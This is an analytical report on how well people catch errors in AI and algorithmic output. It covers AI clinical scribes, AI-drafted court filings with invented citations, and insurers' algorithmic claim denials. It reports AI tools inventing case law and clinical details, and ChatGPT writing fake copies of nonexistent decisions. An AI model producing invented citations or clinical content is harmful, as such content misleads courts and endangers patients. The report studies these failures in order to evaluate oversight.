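The comparison favoured the model in other ways. Wang and colleagues had chosen Qwen3 because it performed best of five models on reports from the same hospital. The test also used only faulty reports, so it couldn't measure false alarms. In the full audit, about one in ten of the reports Qwen3 flagged had no errors. The model's advantage in finding errors may therefore be smaller than the measured one.

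People wrote all the drafts, so the 4.6% is best used as a baseline for ordinary professional review. A hospital could compare its reviewed AI drafts with that baseline.

### Errors in AI-drafted clinical notes

Many doctors now use an AI "scribe", which listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. The 31 participating doctors assessed 356 of the drafts from their own consultations.

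They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real but misplaced or misattributed content in 9.3%. About two thirds had no problems. In 5.3% of the drafts, the doctors judged that an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly said the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor hadn't proposed.

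Inventions were rarer than omissions but more often serious. The doctors rated 9 of the 41 inventions as serious, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. *For the record* reports the same pattern in other research, where 44% of invented sentences could cause major harm, compared with 16.7% of omissions.

The pilot didn't check the final notes, so it shows how much there was to correct but not how much the doctors corrected. Of the 960 notes for which the software company supplied figures, the doctors left 14.9% unedited. Even perfect reviewers could have left more unedited, since about two thirds of the assessed drafts needed no correction. The differences between doctors are more worrying. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, a range that is hard to explain by differences in the drafts alone.

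The true error rate in the drafts may also be higher, because the doctors who assessed them were the ones who would normally correct them. An error these doctors tended to overlook would be missing from both the corrections and the audit.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared AI drafts with the notes doctors produced by editing them. In a simulated record system at a hospital in Seoul, six emergency doctors manually wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the invention, but the least experienced one left it in.

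The doctors had written up the same patient shortly before, which must have made the false splint easier to notice. The omissions were less clear-cut, because Song and colleagues found that the six missing items were also absent from 58% of the doctors' handwritten versions of those cases.

Three other emergency doctors then rated all the notes without knowing how they had been written. On a five-point scale, the raw drafts scored 4.45 for correctness, the edited drafts 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. Completeness followed the same order. Editing made the notes more concise, but apparently also slightly less correct and complete. In this study, most of the improvement over handwritten notes came from the AI rather than the review. The differences are small, though, and the raters often disagreed about correctness. When Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first look at a case,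 editing no longer made a significant difference to correctness or completeness.

### Who corrected the dictated notes?

*For the record* credits human review with a large drop in dictation errors, a finding that comes from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They examined 217 notes that doctors at two US health systems had dictated in 2016, comparing each version of a note with a careful transcript of the recording. The software's raw text had a clinically significant error in 63.6% of notes. That share fell to 14.7% after a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and to 7.8% after the doctor reviewed and signed the note.

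Transcriptionists cut the significant errors from 468 to 41, a drop of 91%. The doctors' review then cut them by about half, to 21. The transcriptionists had the recording and were paid to correct the text, while the doctors relied on their memory of the patient and had many other tasks. The doctors also saw only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed, so the smaller drop doesn't show that doctors are worse at finding the same errors.

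But some doctors clearly didn't read closely. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the doctor to replace. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Noticing question marks takes no medical skill, so these doctors had probably signed without a proper review.

A hospital that sends AI drafts straight to the doctor can't count on the same improvement, because it has removed the person who produced most of it. Today's software may well make fewer errors in its drafts.

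### Where the trials and experiments disagree

Radiologists' sensitivity fell with AI in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues but rose with AI in the MASAI trial. At least part of the difference comes from the experiment's unusually high share of cancers, which had made radiologists more suspicious than they are in ordinary screening. Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer in ordinary screening.

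The MASAI trial is much better evidence than the experiments for a health service deciding whether to adopt AI-supported screening, because it used real patients and its two years of follow-up revealed errors that nobody noticed at the time. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when the AI fails, because a trial of a good tool contains few failures, and those in MASAI have not yet been analysed separately.

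The studies of drafted text are harder to reconcile. Primary care physicians missed two thirds of the errors that Biro and colleagues put into draft messages, while five of the six doctors in Seoul removed the invented splint. The Seoul study found only one invention in 50 drafts, which is too little evidence to suggest that doctors usually catch AI errors. The tasks also differed. The doctors in Seoul knew the cases and had to delete a false statement, whereas the primary care physicians sometimes had to notice that a warning was missing.

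A good trial result is also specific to the software version tested and the people who used it. MASAI enrolled women for less than two years, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI as evidence of its safety accumulates. Many Swedish regions have already begun introducing AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

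Newer software doesn't necessarily fix the errors that matter most for review. In the Norwegian data, an updated version of MASAI's tool gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the figure hardly changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%.

Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so they can test future versions of the AI tool on them. These tests will show whether a new version scores the same cancers higher or lower, but not whether radiologists who are used to the tool would notice its new mistakes.

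## Lawyers checking AI-written court filings

Law has no equivalent of the MASAI trial. Most evidence on how lawyers review AI-written filings comes from court records of failures, in which a lawyer signed a filing that contained false citations and an opponent or a judge noticed.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, began collecting these decisions in April 2025 to find out whether "hallucinations", material invented by AI, were really a problem in court. His *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, apart from a few cases where AI use remained unconfirmed. He notes that the full number of fake citations is "necessarily wider".

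The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill reported a total of 2,184 on 10 October, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put it at 2,334 on 23 November. For the United States alone, Langham (2026) gives 11 cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July.

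The growth in cases may have stopped. Charlotin had recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far, and he largely credits better AI models for the decline. The recent figures will probably rise, though, because he keeps finding older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of the additions apparently date from earlier quarters.

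Most of the cases are not evidence about professional review, because the person who filed the document had no lawyer. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed the US cases in the database up to October 2025 and found that 114 involved lawyers and 160 involved people who represented themselves. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that people without lawyers were still the majority in November 2026.

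About 90% of the law firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. But small firms dominate the profession, and nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings they produce, so the figure doesn't show that they are more careless. The database also includes large firms, one of which has described its failure in unusual detail.

### How Sullivan & Cromwell's checks failed

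On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, filed an emergency motion in a federal bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained false citations and quotations. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, raised the problem. Andrew Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, learned of the errors on 16 April. Two days later he wrote to the judge to apologise and said the firm would file a corrected motion the same day.

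In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described its existing safeguards. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and the firm tracked who had completed them. It trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation and any other information they received from an AI. The lawyers who prepared the motion didn't follow the AI policy. The firm's separate process for reviewing legal citations, whatever their source, also missed the AI's errors, along with others that seem to have been human mistakes.

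The letter lists 42 corrections, 21 of them in the emergency motion. Many concern real decisions. For example, the motion quoted a sentence from a bankruptcy decision, *Soundview Elite*, about irreparable harm. The correction replaces the quotation with a paraphrase and changes the volume number, page numbers and year. Someone who searched for the case by name would have found it and might have concluded that the citation was correct.

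The motion nominally had four safeguards: the training, the written rule, the drafter's own check and the citation review. Training and rules catch errors only if they lead someone to check, so once the drafter skipped that step, the citation review was the only check left inside the firm.

Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors let 4% through. If nobody does the first check, 20% get through, or more if the second reviewer is less careful because they assume it was done. A tight deadline can also weaken both checks at once. The letter doesn't explain why the citation review failed, so these are only possibilities in this case. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'* (2026) suggests another possibility, that people edit more lightly when they join the work late and receive a finished draft. The article acknowledges that its writer doesn't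 know how much of the firm's process was automated.

The firm attributes the other 21 corrections, in five accompanying documents, to people rather than AI. The errors include wrong paragraph numbers and the wrong title for a United Nations report. The firm's review also missed ordinary mistakes, so the case is weak evidence that AI errors are especially hard to catch.

Lawyers' briefs contained citation errors long before AI. Princeton researchers found more than ten in appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, including a case cited to volume 216 instead of 276. Their summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, says that invented citations were exceedingly rare then. An invented quotation is more serious than a wrong volume number because it can mislead a judge about the law.

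### Opponents as reviewers

Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found within about a week errors that Sullivan & Cromwell's own review had missed. An opponent has a motive to search for errors, had no part in writing the brief, and usually has to read the cited cases to answer them. It is therefore less likely than a colleague of the drafter to make the same mistakes as the drafter.

The best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), also came to light this way. Two lawyers had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's entry, the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

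An opponent can also check a correction. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief and not verifying the citations, and filed a new version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The defendants then wrote to the court again.

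This safeguard fails when the opponent has no lawyer to check the filing. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case from November 2025 listed in an earlier version of *AI Hallucination Cases*, a lawyer cited three invented decisions against someone without a lawyer. The judge complained that no adversary could point out the fakes and that the court had spent its own time investigating them. The safeguard can also come too late. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion asked for some relief without prior notice to the other side, and a judge may act on such a request before any opponent has read the brief.

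Hicks warns that AI mistakes also include arguments that hurt the client without drawing attention. For example, if a brief concedes a point it should have contested, the other side will simply accept the concession.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that when the people who file documents don't verify citations, the work moves to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges. An error that Boies Schiller Flexner catches is still one that Sullivan & Cromwell's review missed. Anyone relying on the approval of the lawyers who sign would need to know what share of errors those lawyers catch themselves.

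### Why the records yield no catch rate

The database gives only a minimum count of false citations, and nobody knows how many are missing from it.

Suppose lawyers review and file 200,000 AI-drafted briefs a year, each draft contains one false citation, and courts write about 1,000 of these errors in their decisions. If those were the only errors the lawyers missed, they caught 99.5%. If courts write about only one missed error in 50, the lawyers missed 50,000 and caught 75%, but the database would still show 1,000.

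Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered", and 2,334 is a small number compared with all the litigation in the world. It may be small because most lawyers who use AI check its citations, or because most false citations go unnoticed.

The number of AI-assisted filings is uncertain too. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which AI-generated text, as identified by a detector, rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. These figures supply only part of the missing denominator, because complaints open lawsuits and usually focus more on facts than on earlier cases. Some also come from people without lawyers, and a detector can't identify AI research that a lawyer has rewritten. The database may also include cases that don't belong there. In one involving the insurer Liberty Mutual, the court later accepted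 a technical audit suggesting that the errors had a human source.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were invented. Preprint moderators and journals had stopped only a fraction of them. A similar audit of a random sample of court filings, using the logic of an elusion test, would give a better estimate of how many contain nonexistent cases.

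Even that audit would measure the residual error rate, not the catch rate. Measuring the catch rate would require giving lawyers planted errors, as Biro and colleagues did with physicians, but no such experiment with practising lawyers appears to have been published. Williams, who works for the New York courts, finds that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail but not how likely someone is to catch the failure.

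Much of the material for such an experiment already exists. Liu and colleagues have assembled 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real briefs with planted errors. They used the excerpts to test AI models, but researchers could give the same excerpts to lawyers working under a realistic deadline.

### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

Liu and colleagues sort false citations into five types:

| Type | What is wrong | What a reviewer needs |
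|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | No such case exists | A database search |
| Mismatched name | The reference belongs to a different case | A database search |
| Wrong page | The cited page doesn't support the point | The opinion, with official page numbers |
| Misquotation | The quoted words aren't in the opinion | The text of the opinion |
| Misrepresentation | The case doesn't support the claim | A careful reading of the opinion |

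The first two checks are bounded and take a minute or so. This makes the court records informative, because a lawyer who files an invented case has missed an error that almost any check would have exposed. Of the 24 most recent cases involving lawyers in the November 2025 version of Charlotin's database, 21 included at least one invented case or law.

That share probably reflects which errors get detected more than which errors lawyers make. An opponent can prove in minutes that a case doesn't exist, and a judge needs no legal argument to agree. But if a brief overstates what a real decision held, the opponent may treat it as ordinary advocacy, and the court may reject the argument without mentioning AI.

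Misdescribed cases are harder to notice than invented ones because a lawyer who looks them up will find that they exist. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study based on interviews with public defenders, quotes one who had used the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two largest legal databases. In the defender's example, a tool asked about temporary insanity in Missouri might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case, but the lawyer would read the case and find that it doesn't say this.

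Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten invented authorities and seven real ones that the lawyers had misrepresented, though the case became famous for the invented ones.

### How often the tools are wrong

The most cited error rates for legal research tools come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025). Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 questions to two tools from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and one from LexisNexis. These tools search a legal database, and a language model then writes an answer based on what the search finds. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, although some vendors had advertised the answers as free of hallucinations. GPT-4 without such a search hallucinated more often.

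Their definition covers false statements about the law as well as false claims that a source supports a statement. In one answer, the LexisNexis tool relied on *Casey*, an abortion decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who looked up *Casey* would have found a real case that said what the tool claimed, and would have needed to know that it was no longer the law to catch the error.

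These figures describe older products, so they aren't a good estimate of what lawyers face today. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* advises reading the study with caution in 2026 for this reason. The researchers also designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so everyday questions may be easier. The tools still make mistakes, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals case, as an example.

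A newer comparison is more favourable to AI. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI reported that AI tools matched or beat human lawyers in the accuracy of their legal research (LawNext, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). The test used 200 questions on US law and covered ChatGPT and three specialist tools. It left out the market leaders, Westlaw and LexisNexis (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*), so it can't show whether those products have improved. The results suggest that a lawyer who does the research without AI will also make mistakes.

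In a study of ordinary chatbots published in June 2026, Liu and colleagues asked eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT to write 92 legal documents, then checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from 2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures count only the first two types of error in the table, so they are minimums.

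At an error rate of 6.57%, a brief with 20 citations would contain 1.3 false ones on average. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. The reviewer's workload can therefore grow even if the error rate falls. The study tested no models newer than GPT-5.1, and this year's models may do better, which would fit Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline in cases.

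### Failing to look and failing to see

A defender of human oversight can reply that these lawyers didn't try to check the citations, so the cases don't show how well a lawyer catches errors after opening the cited decisions.

For invented cases, this is mostly right. The lawyer in *Leiske* admitted not verifying the citations. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another lawyer, whose law clerk had found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were absent from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The clerk had caught the problem in the first draft, and the checking lapsed only after the revision.

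Such admissions are fairly credible, because a lawyer who had checked carefully and missed something subtle would have a better excuse. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads and limited support staff, and says that many of the lawyers hadn't understood that AI could invent cases. But the judge in the Claude case fined the lawyer $1,000 and wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse".

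The reply is less convincing for the other errors. Sullivan & Cromwell says that its citation review "did not identify" the mistakes, which suggests that someone did the review, though perhaps without opening the decisions. Some lawyers also lack the means to check citations properly. The lawyers in *Mata* said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, and free databases often omit the official page numbers. Nobody has measured how often an attentive lawyer notices that a filing misdescribes a case. The public defender noticed by reading the case, but lawyers who are interviewed can only describe the errors they found.

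If errors are spread evenly, the two kinds of failure combine simply:

catch rate = share of citations checked × share of errors found when checked

A lawyer who checks 70% of the citations and finds 95% of the errors among them catches about 67% of all the errors. Finding every error in the citations they check would raise that only to 70%, while checking every citation would raise it to 95%. An experiment in which lawyers know they are being tested mostly measures how well they find errors in the citations they check, while court records are mostly evidence about how many citations they check.

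If the failures happened mainly because lawyers didn't check, the records show that being able to review AI output isn't enough, but not that lawyers are unable to do it. They had legal training and a personal duty to check, and they risked fines and public embarrassment if they skipped a search that takes a minute. Some skipped it anyway, and punishment didn't always change that. Pfefferkorn found one family-court lawyer whom courts had called out in four cases within 30 days.

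Courts have responded by spelling out the duty. Florida now requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires careful review of AI-assisted filings and treats the signature as proof of that review. Williams argues that such rules substitute procedure for evidence, since no one has shown how well the required review works. Sullivan & Cromwell had a stricter rule of its own, which failed because nobody made sure that the lawyers followed it. A court could instead ask for something that is hard to produce without looking at the source, such as a copy of the page that supports each citation. Software can also do some of the checking.

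None of this helps a lawyer find a case that the draft leaves out, which requires redoing the research. Williams cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-written filings omit decisions that bind the court.

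## Insurance doctors signing algorithmic claim denials

The law firm that found Sullivan & Cromwell's false citations had something to gain by looking for them. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a medical test, the patient and the patient's doctor are usually the only outsiders who could notice, and they seldom contest the decision. The evidence on how insurers' doctors review proposed denials therefore comes mostly from internal documents, lawsuits and appeal statistics.

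### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna says its PXDX system automatically approves claims with a correct diagnosis code. The system sends claims whose procedure and diagnosis don't match to medical directors as batches of proposed denials. According to internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

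At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor. At five minutes each, a modest amount of time for reviewing a patient's record, they would have taken 25,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 320 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 78 full-time reviewers.

Cigna sends its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they have cleared. Three of them apparently signed most of the denials. In the first two months of 2022, one denied 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000.

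Cigna disputes the average time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit over PXDX, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other. The scorecard limits what the true figure could be, though. A director who worked 320 hours and did nothing except deny 121,000 claims would have had 9.5 seconds for each. (This assumes that the scorecard counts denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.)

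### What the doctors could see

Cigna says its critics have misunderstood the process. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, calling ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and saying that PXDX checks whether a patient's plan covers a treatment. Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. According to Cigna's part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

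Former employees say the directors clicked without reviewing anything. Even Cigna's account doesn't mention the patient's medical record. If that account is right, the director looked at much the same information as the program. That would be enough to catch a mistake in the program, such as a diagnosis that Cigna's policy accepts but its list omits. But even a long look at that information wouldn't usually reveal that the clinic had typed the wrong code, or that something in the patient's history justified the test.

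PXDX is a simple matching rule, so the case is evidence about doctors' sign-off rather than the quality of AI. The case doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, whose team created PXDX, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. But even if 99% of the 300,000 denials were right, 3,000 would have been wrong, and doctors signing at that speed had little chance of finding them.

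The best defence of batch approval is that a fixed rule treats identical codes the same way, so a doctor could examine the rule once, check a sample of its results and reasonably approve the rest together. This works less well for newer AI tools, which read free text and may treat two similar patients differently. The lawsuit also says Cigna promised its members that a medical director would decide whether their care was necessary, and batch approval does not meet that promise.

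### Cheaper than a real review

A 2014 decision shows why Cigna didn't pay for slower reviews. The company was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. According to a corporate presentation that ProPublica saw, Cigna was then paying every claim for the test without opening the patient's file. Adding the test would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial.

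Ordinary denials could cost a few hundred dollars each to process. At $200 each, 17,800 denials would cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save. The likely alternative to PXDX for this test was therefore to keep paying every claim without looking at it, rather than to review every denial carefully. A law that forced insurers to review each denial properly might likewise lead them to pay claims without looking, which would protect patients from wrong denials but also pay for some unnecessary tests.

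A brief review might still have been affordable. If a medical director costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, less than a tenth of the $135 saved. Collecting the patient's records would add to that cost, and neither Cigna nor its critics have published a breakdown.

### A ruling about pushing the button

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, four months after ProPublica's article. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors denied claims in batches without opening patients' files. It repeats the 1.2-second figure but cites the article as its source, so the complaint is not independent evidence for that figure.

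In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd decided which parts of the case could go ahead. Cigna had argued that because its doctors used PXDX, a medical director made each decision, as the patients' plans required. Drozd rejected this reading of the plans in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plans' plain language.

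The judge's ruling is a clear legal statement that sign-off alone doesn't satisfy a promise of review, but it isn't a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. At this stage, a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decide whether they would amount to a legal wrong. As Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) points out, the judge doesn't decide the merits.

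Drozd also ruled against the patients on important points. He dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, so the court hasn't found that any of the denials was wrong. Three of the six patients couldn't challenge PXDX because a Cigna medical officer stated that the system hadn't handled their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

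Other insurers have made the same reply, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that disproving it can be difficult. Patients see the denial but not the process behind it. Even a letter that names the software may tell them little. One of the plaintiffs says he received a denial letter in 2016 that mentioned PXDX, but learned that Cigna was using it to review his claims only when he read ProPublica's article in 2023. (Cigna denies sending that letter.)

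The case may eventually provide better evidence. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and lawyers had questioned several of its employees under oath. Two named plaintiffs remained. The two sides proposed to finish arguing about whether the case can proceed as a class action in March 2027, and the court had set a trial for November 2027.

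### UnitedHealth and the 1% target

The other prominent lawsuit concerns nH Predict, software that makes predictions instead of matching codes. It estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. The software comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The families of two deceased members sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in violation of its insurance agreements.

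The allegation most relevant to review is that managers expected employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, employees had practically no room to disagree with the software. If it applied to an employee's average, they could give one patient two extra days only by taking two days from others. Either way, an employee who always followed the software would meet the target, while one who corrected its mistakes might miss it.

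Such a target would have given UnitedHealth's managers reason to talk to employees who disagreed with the software, whereas Nina Kottler talks to her radiologists who agree with the AI too often. An override rate near zero would then be poor evidence that the software was accurate, because employees would have had other reasons not to override it.

No court has yet decided whether the target existed or how managers enforced it. UnitedHealth also denies the broader accusation that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and it objected to two of the plaintiffs' requests for information because they rested on that "faulty premise." In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge left the question of whether it does for later in the case. An earlier ruling had dismissed several of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth failed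 to honor its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims.

The order, issued on 9 March 2026, granted all or part of the plaintiffs' request for documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth must produce records on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, on the savings it expected and on its internal AI Review Board. It must also produce performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the employees who recommended how long patients should receive care.

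The personnel records could show whether employees suffered for disagreeing with the software. The lawsuit is less likely to show how accurate nH Predict was, since the judge let UnitedHealth withhold its data, rules and source code.

The order also cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. It also can't separate the effect of the software from that of naviHealth's staff and procedures, which UnitedHealth brought in at the same time.

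The case has moved slowly since then. UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs a new deadline of 14 September for expert evidence on whether the case can cover all affected members (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

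### How often insurers reverse themselves

New federal rules required many insurers to publish their 2025 figures on prior authorization. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, collected these figures from the largest companies in three markets. The markets included Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace, which sells plans to individuals.

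| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | ACA Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 67% | 47% | 43% |

These figures cover standard requests for approval before treatment, whereas PXDX rejects bills afterwards. Insurers denied slightly fewer urgent requests. The figures include decisions made with and without AI, and they leave out employer plans, such as those in the Cigna lawsuit.

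KFF says that patients and doctors rarely appeal, but the rules don't require insurers to report how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports a 0% success rate may have rejected every appeal or received none. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in one corporate document that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. The plaintiffs suing Cigna put the share at roughly 0.2%, but they took that figure from KFF's data on Marketplace plans in 2021, not from Cigna's records.

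Because so few people appeal, the success rate of appeals is weak evidence of the error rate across all denials. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 5% of them, and 67% of the appeals succeed, so the insurer reverses 335 denials. If every appeal is decided correctly, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 3%, if the 9,500 unappealed denials were all correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong. Both extremes are implausible, but the appeal data can't show where the true rate falls between them.

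If stronger cases are more likely to be appealed, the share of appeals that succeed is higher than the share of all denials that were wrong. But some patients with equally strong cases give up because the process is complicated, and nobody counts them.

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, as Zachary (2026) explains in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. By September 2026, social media posts were describing the software as an AI with a "90% error rate", according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Even if the plaintiffs' figure is correct, it covers only appealed denials, so it is not the error rate for all denials.

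KFF notes that some appeals may also succeed only because the original request lacked documents. Appeal rules affect the results too. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to examine appeals more closely, which may help explain why more of them succeed there. A high success rate can therefore reflect better review of appeals as well as worse review of the original requests.

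Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. Among large Medicare Advantage insurers, Centene reversed more than 90% of the denials that people appealed, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. Centene's reviewers may have made more mistakes, received worse paperwork or faced a different set of appeals.

The figures show that insurers change many contested decisions when they review them again, often with more information. Estimating how many uncontested denials were wrong would require checking a random sample of all denials against the full medical records.

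### What the law asks of the doctor

California had rules on who may deny care well before its 2024 law, SB 1120. The patients suing Cigna rely on an older section of the state's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician or professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" to deny care as medically unnecessary. State insurance regulations also call for a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of each claim.

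Neither California's rules nor Maryland's requirement of an objective and flexible evaluation sets a minimum review time. SB 1120 comes closest to requiring a minimum amount of evidence, because it lists what the clinician must consider, including the patient's history. A doctor who saw only a procedure code, a diagnosis code and a coverage policy would seem not to meet that requirement. But a regulator can't see whether a doctor considered the required information. Computer logs could show whether the doctor opened the patient's record and for how long. This would help identify doctors who sign without reading, but not those who read carelessly.

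A minimum review time would be easy to enforce but crude. Some denials are simple, such as when a clinic bills twice for the same test, and a doctor who had to spend five minutes on each could leave the file open while doing something else. A requirement to write down the fact in the record that decided the case would be harder to meet without reading the record, although software can now draft that sentence.

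More states are proposing laws on AI in claims review, and the law firm Reed Smith warns insurers that these laws may restrict algorithms they have used for years. However, ERISA, the federal benefits law, limits how far state laws apply to employer plans. Cigna argued that ERISA overrides the patients' claim under California law, but Judge Drozd let two of the patients continue with that claim.

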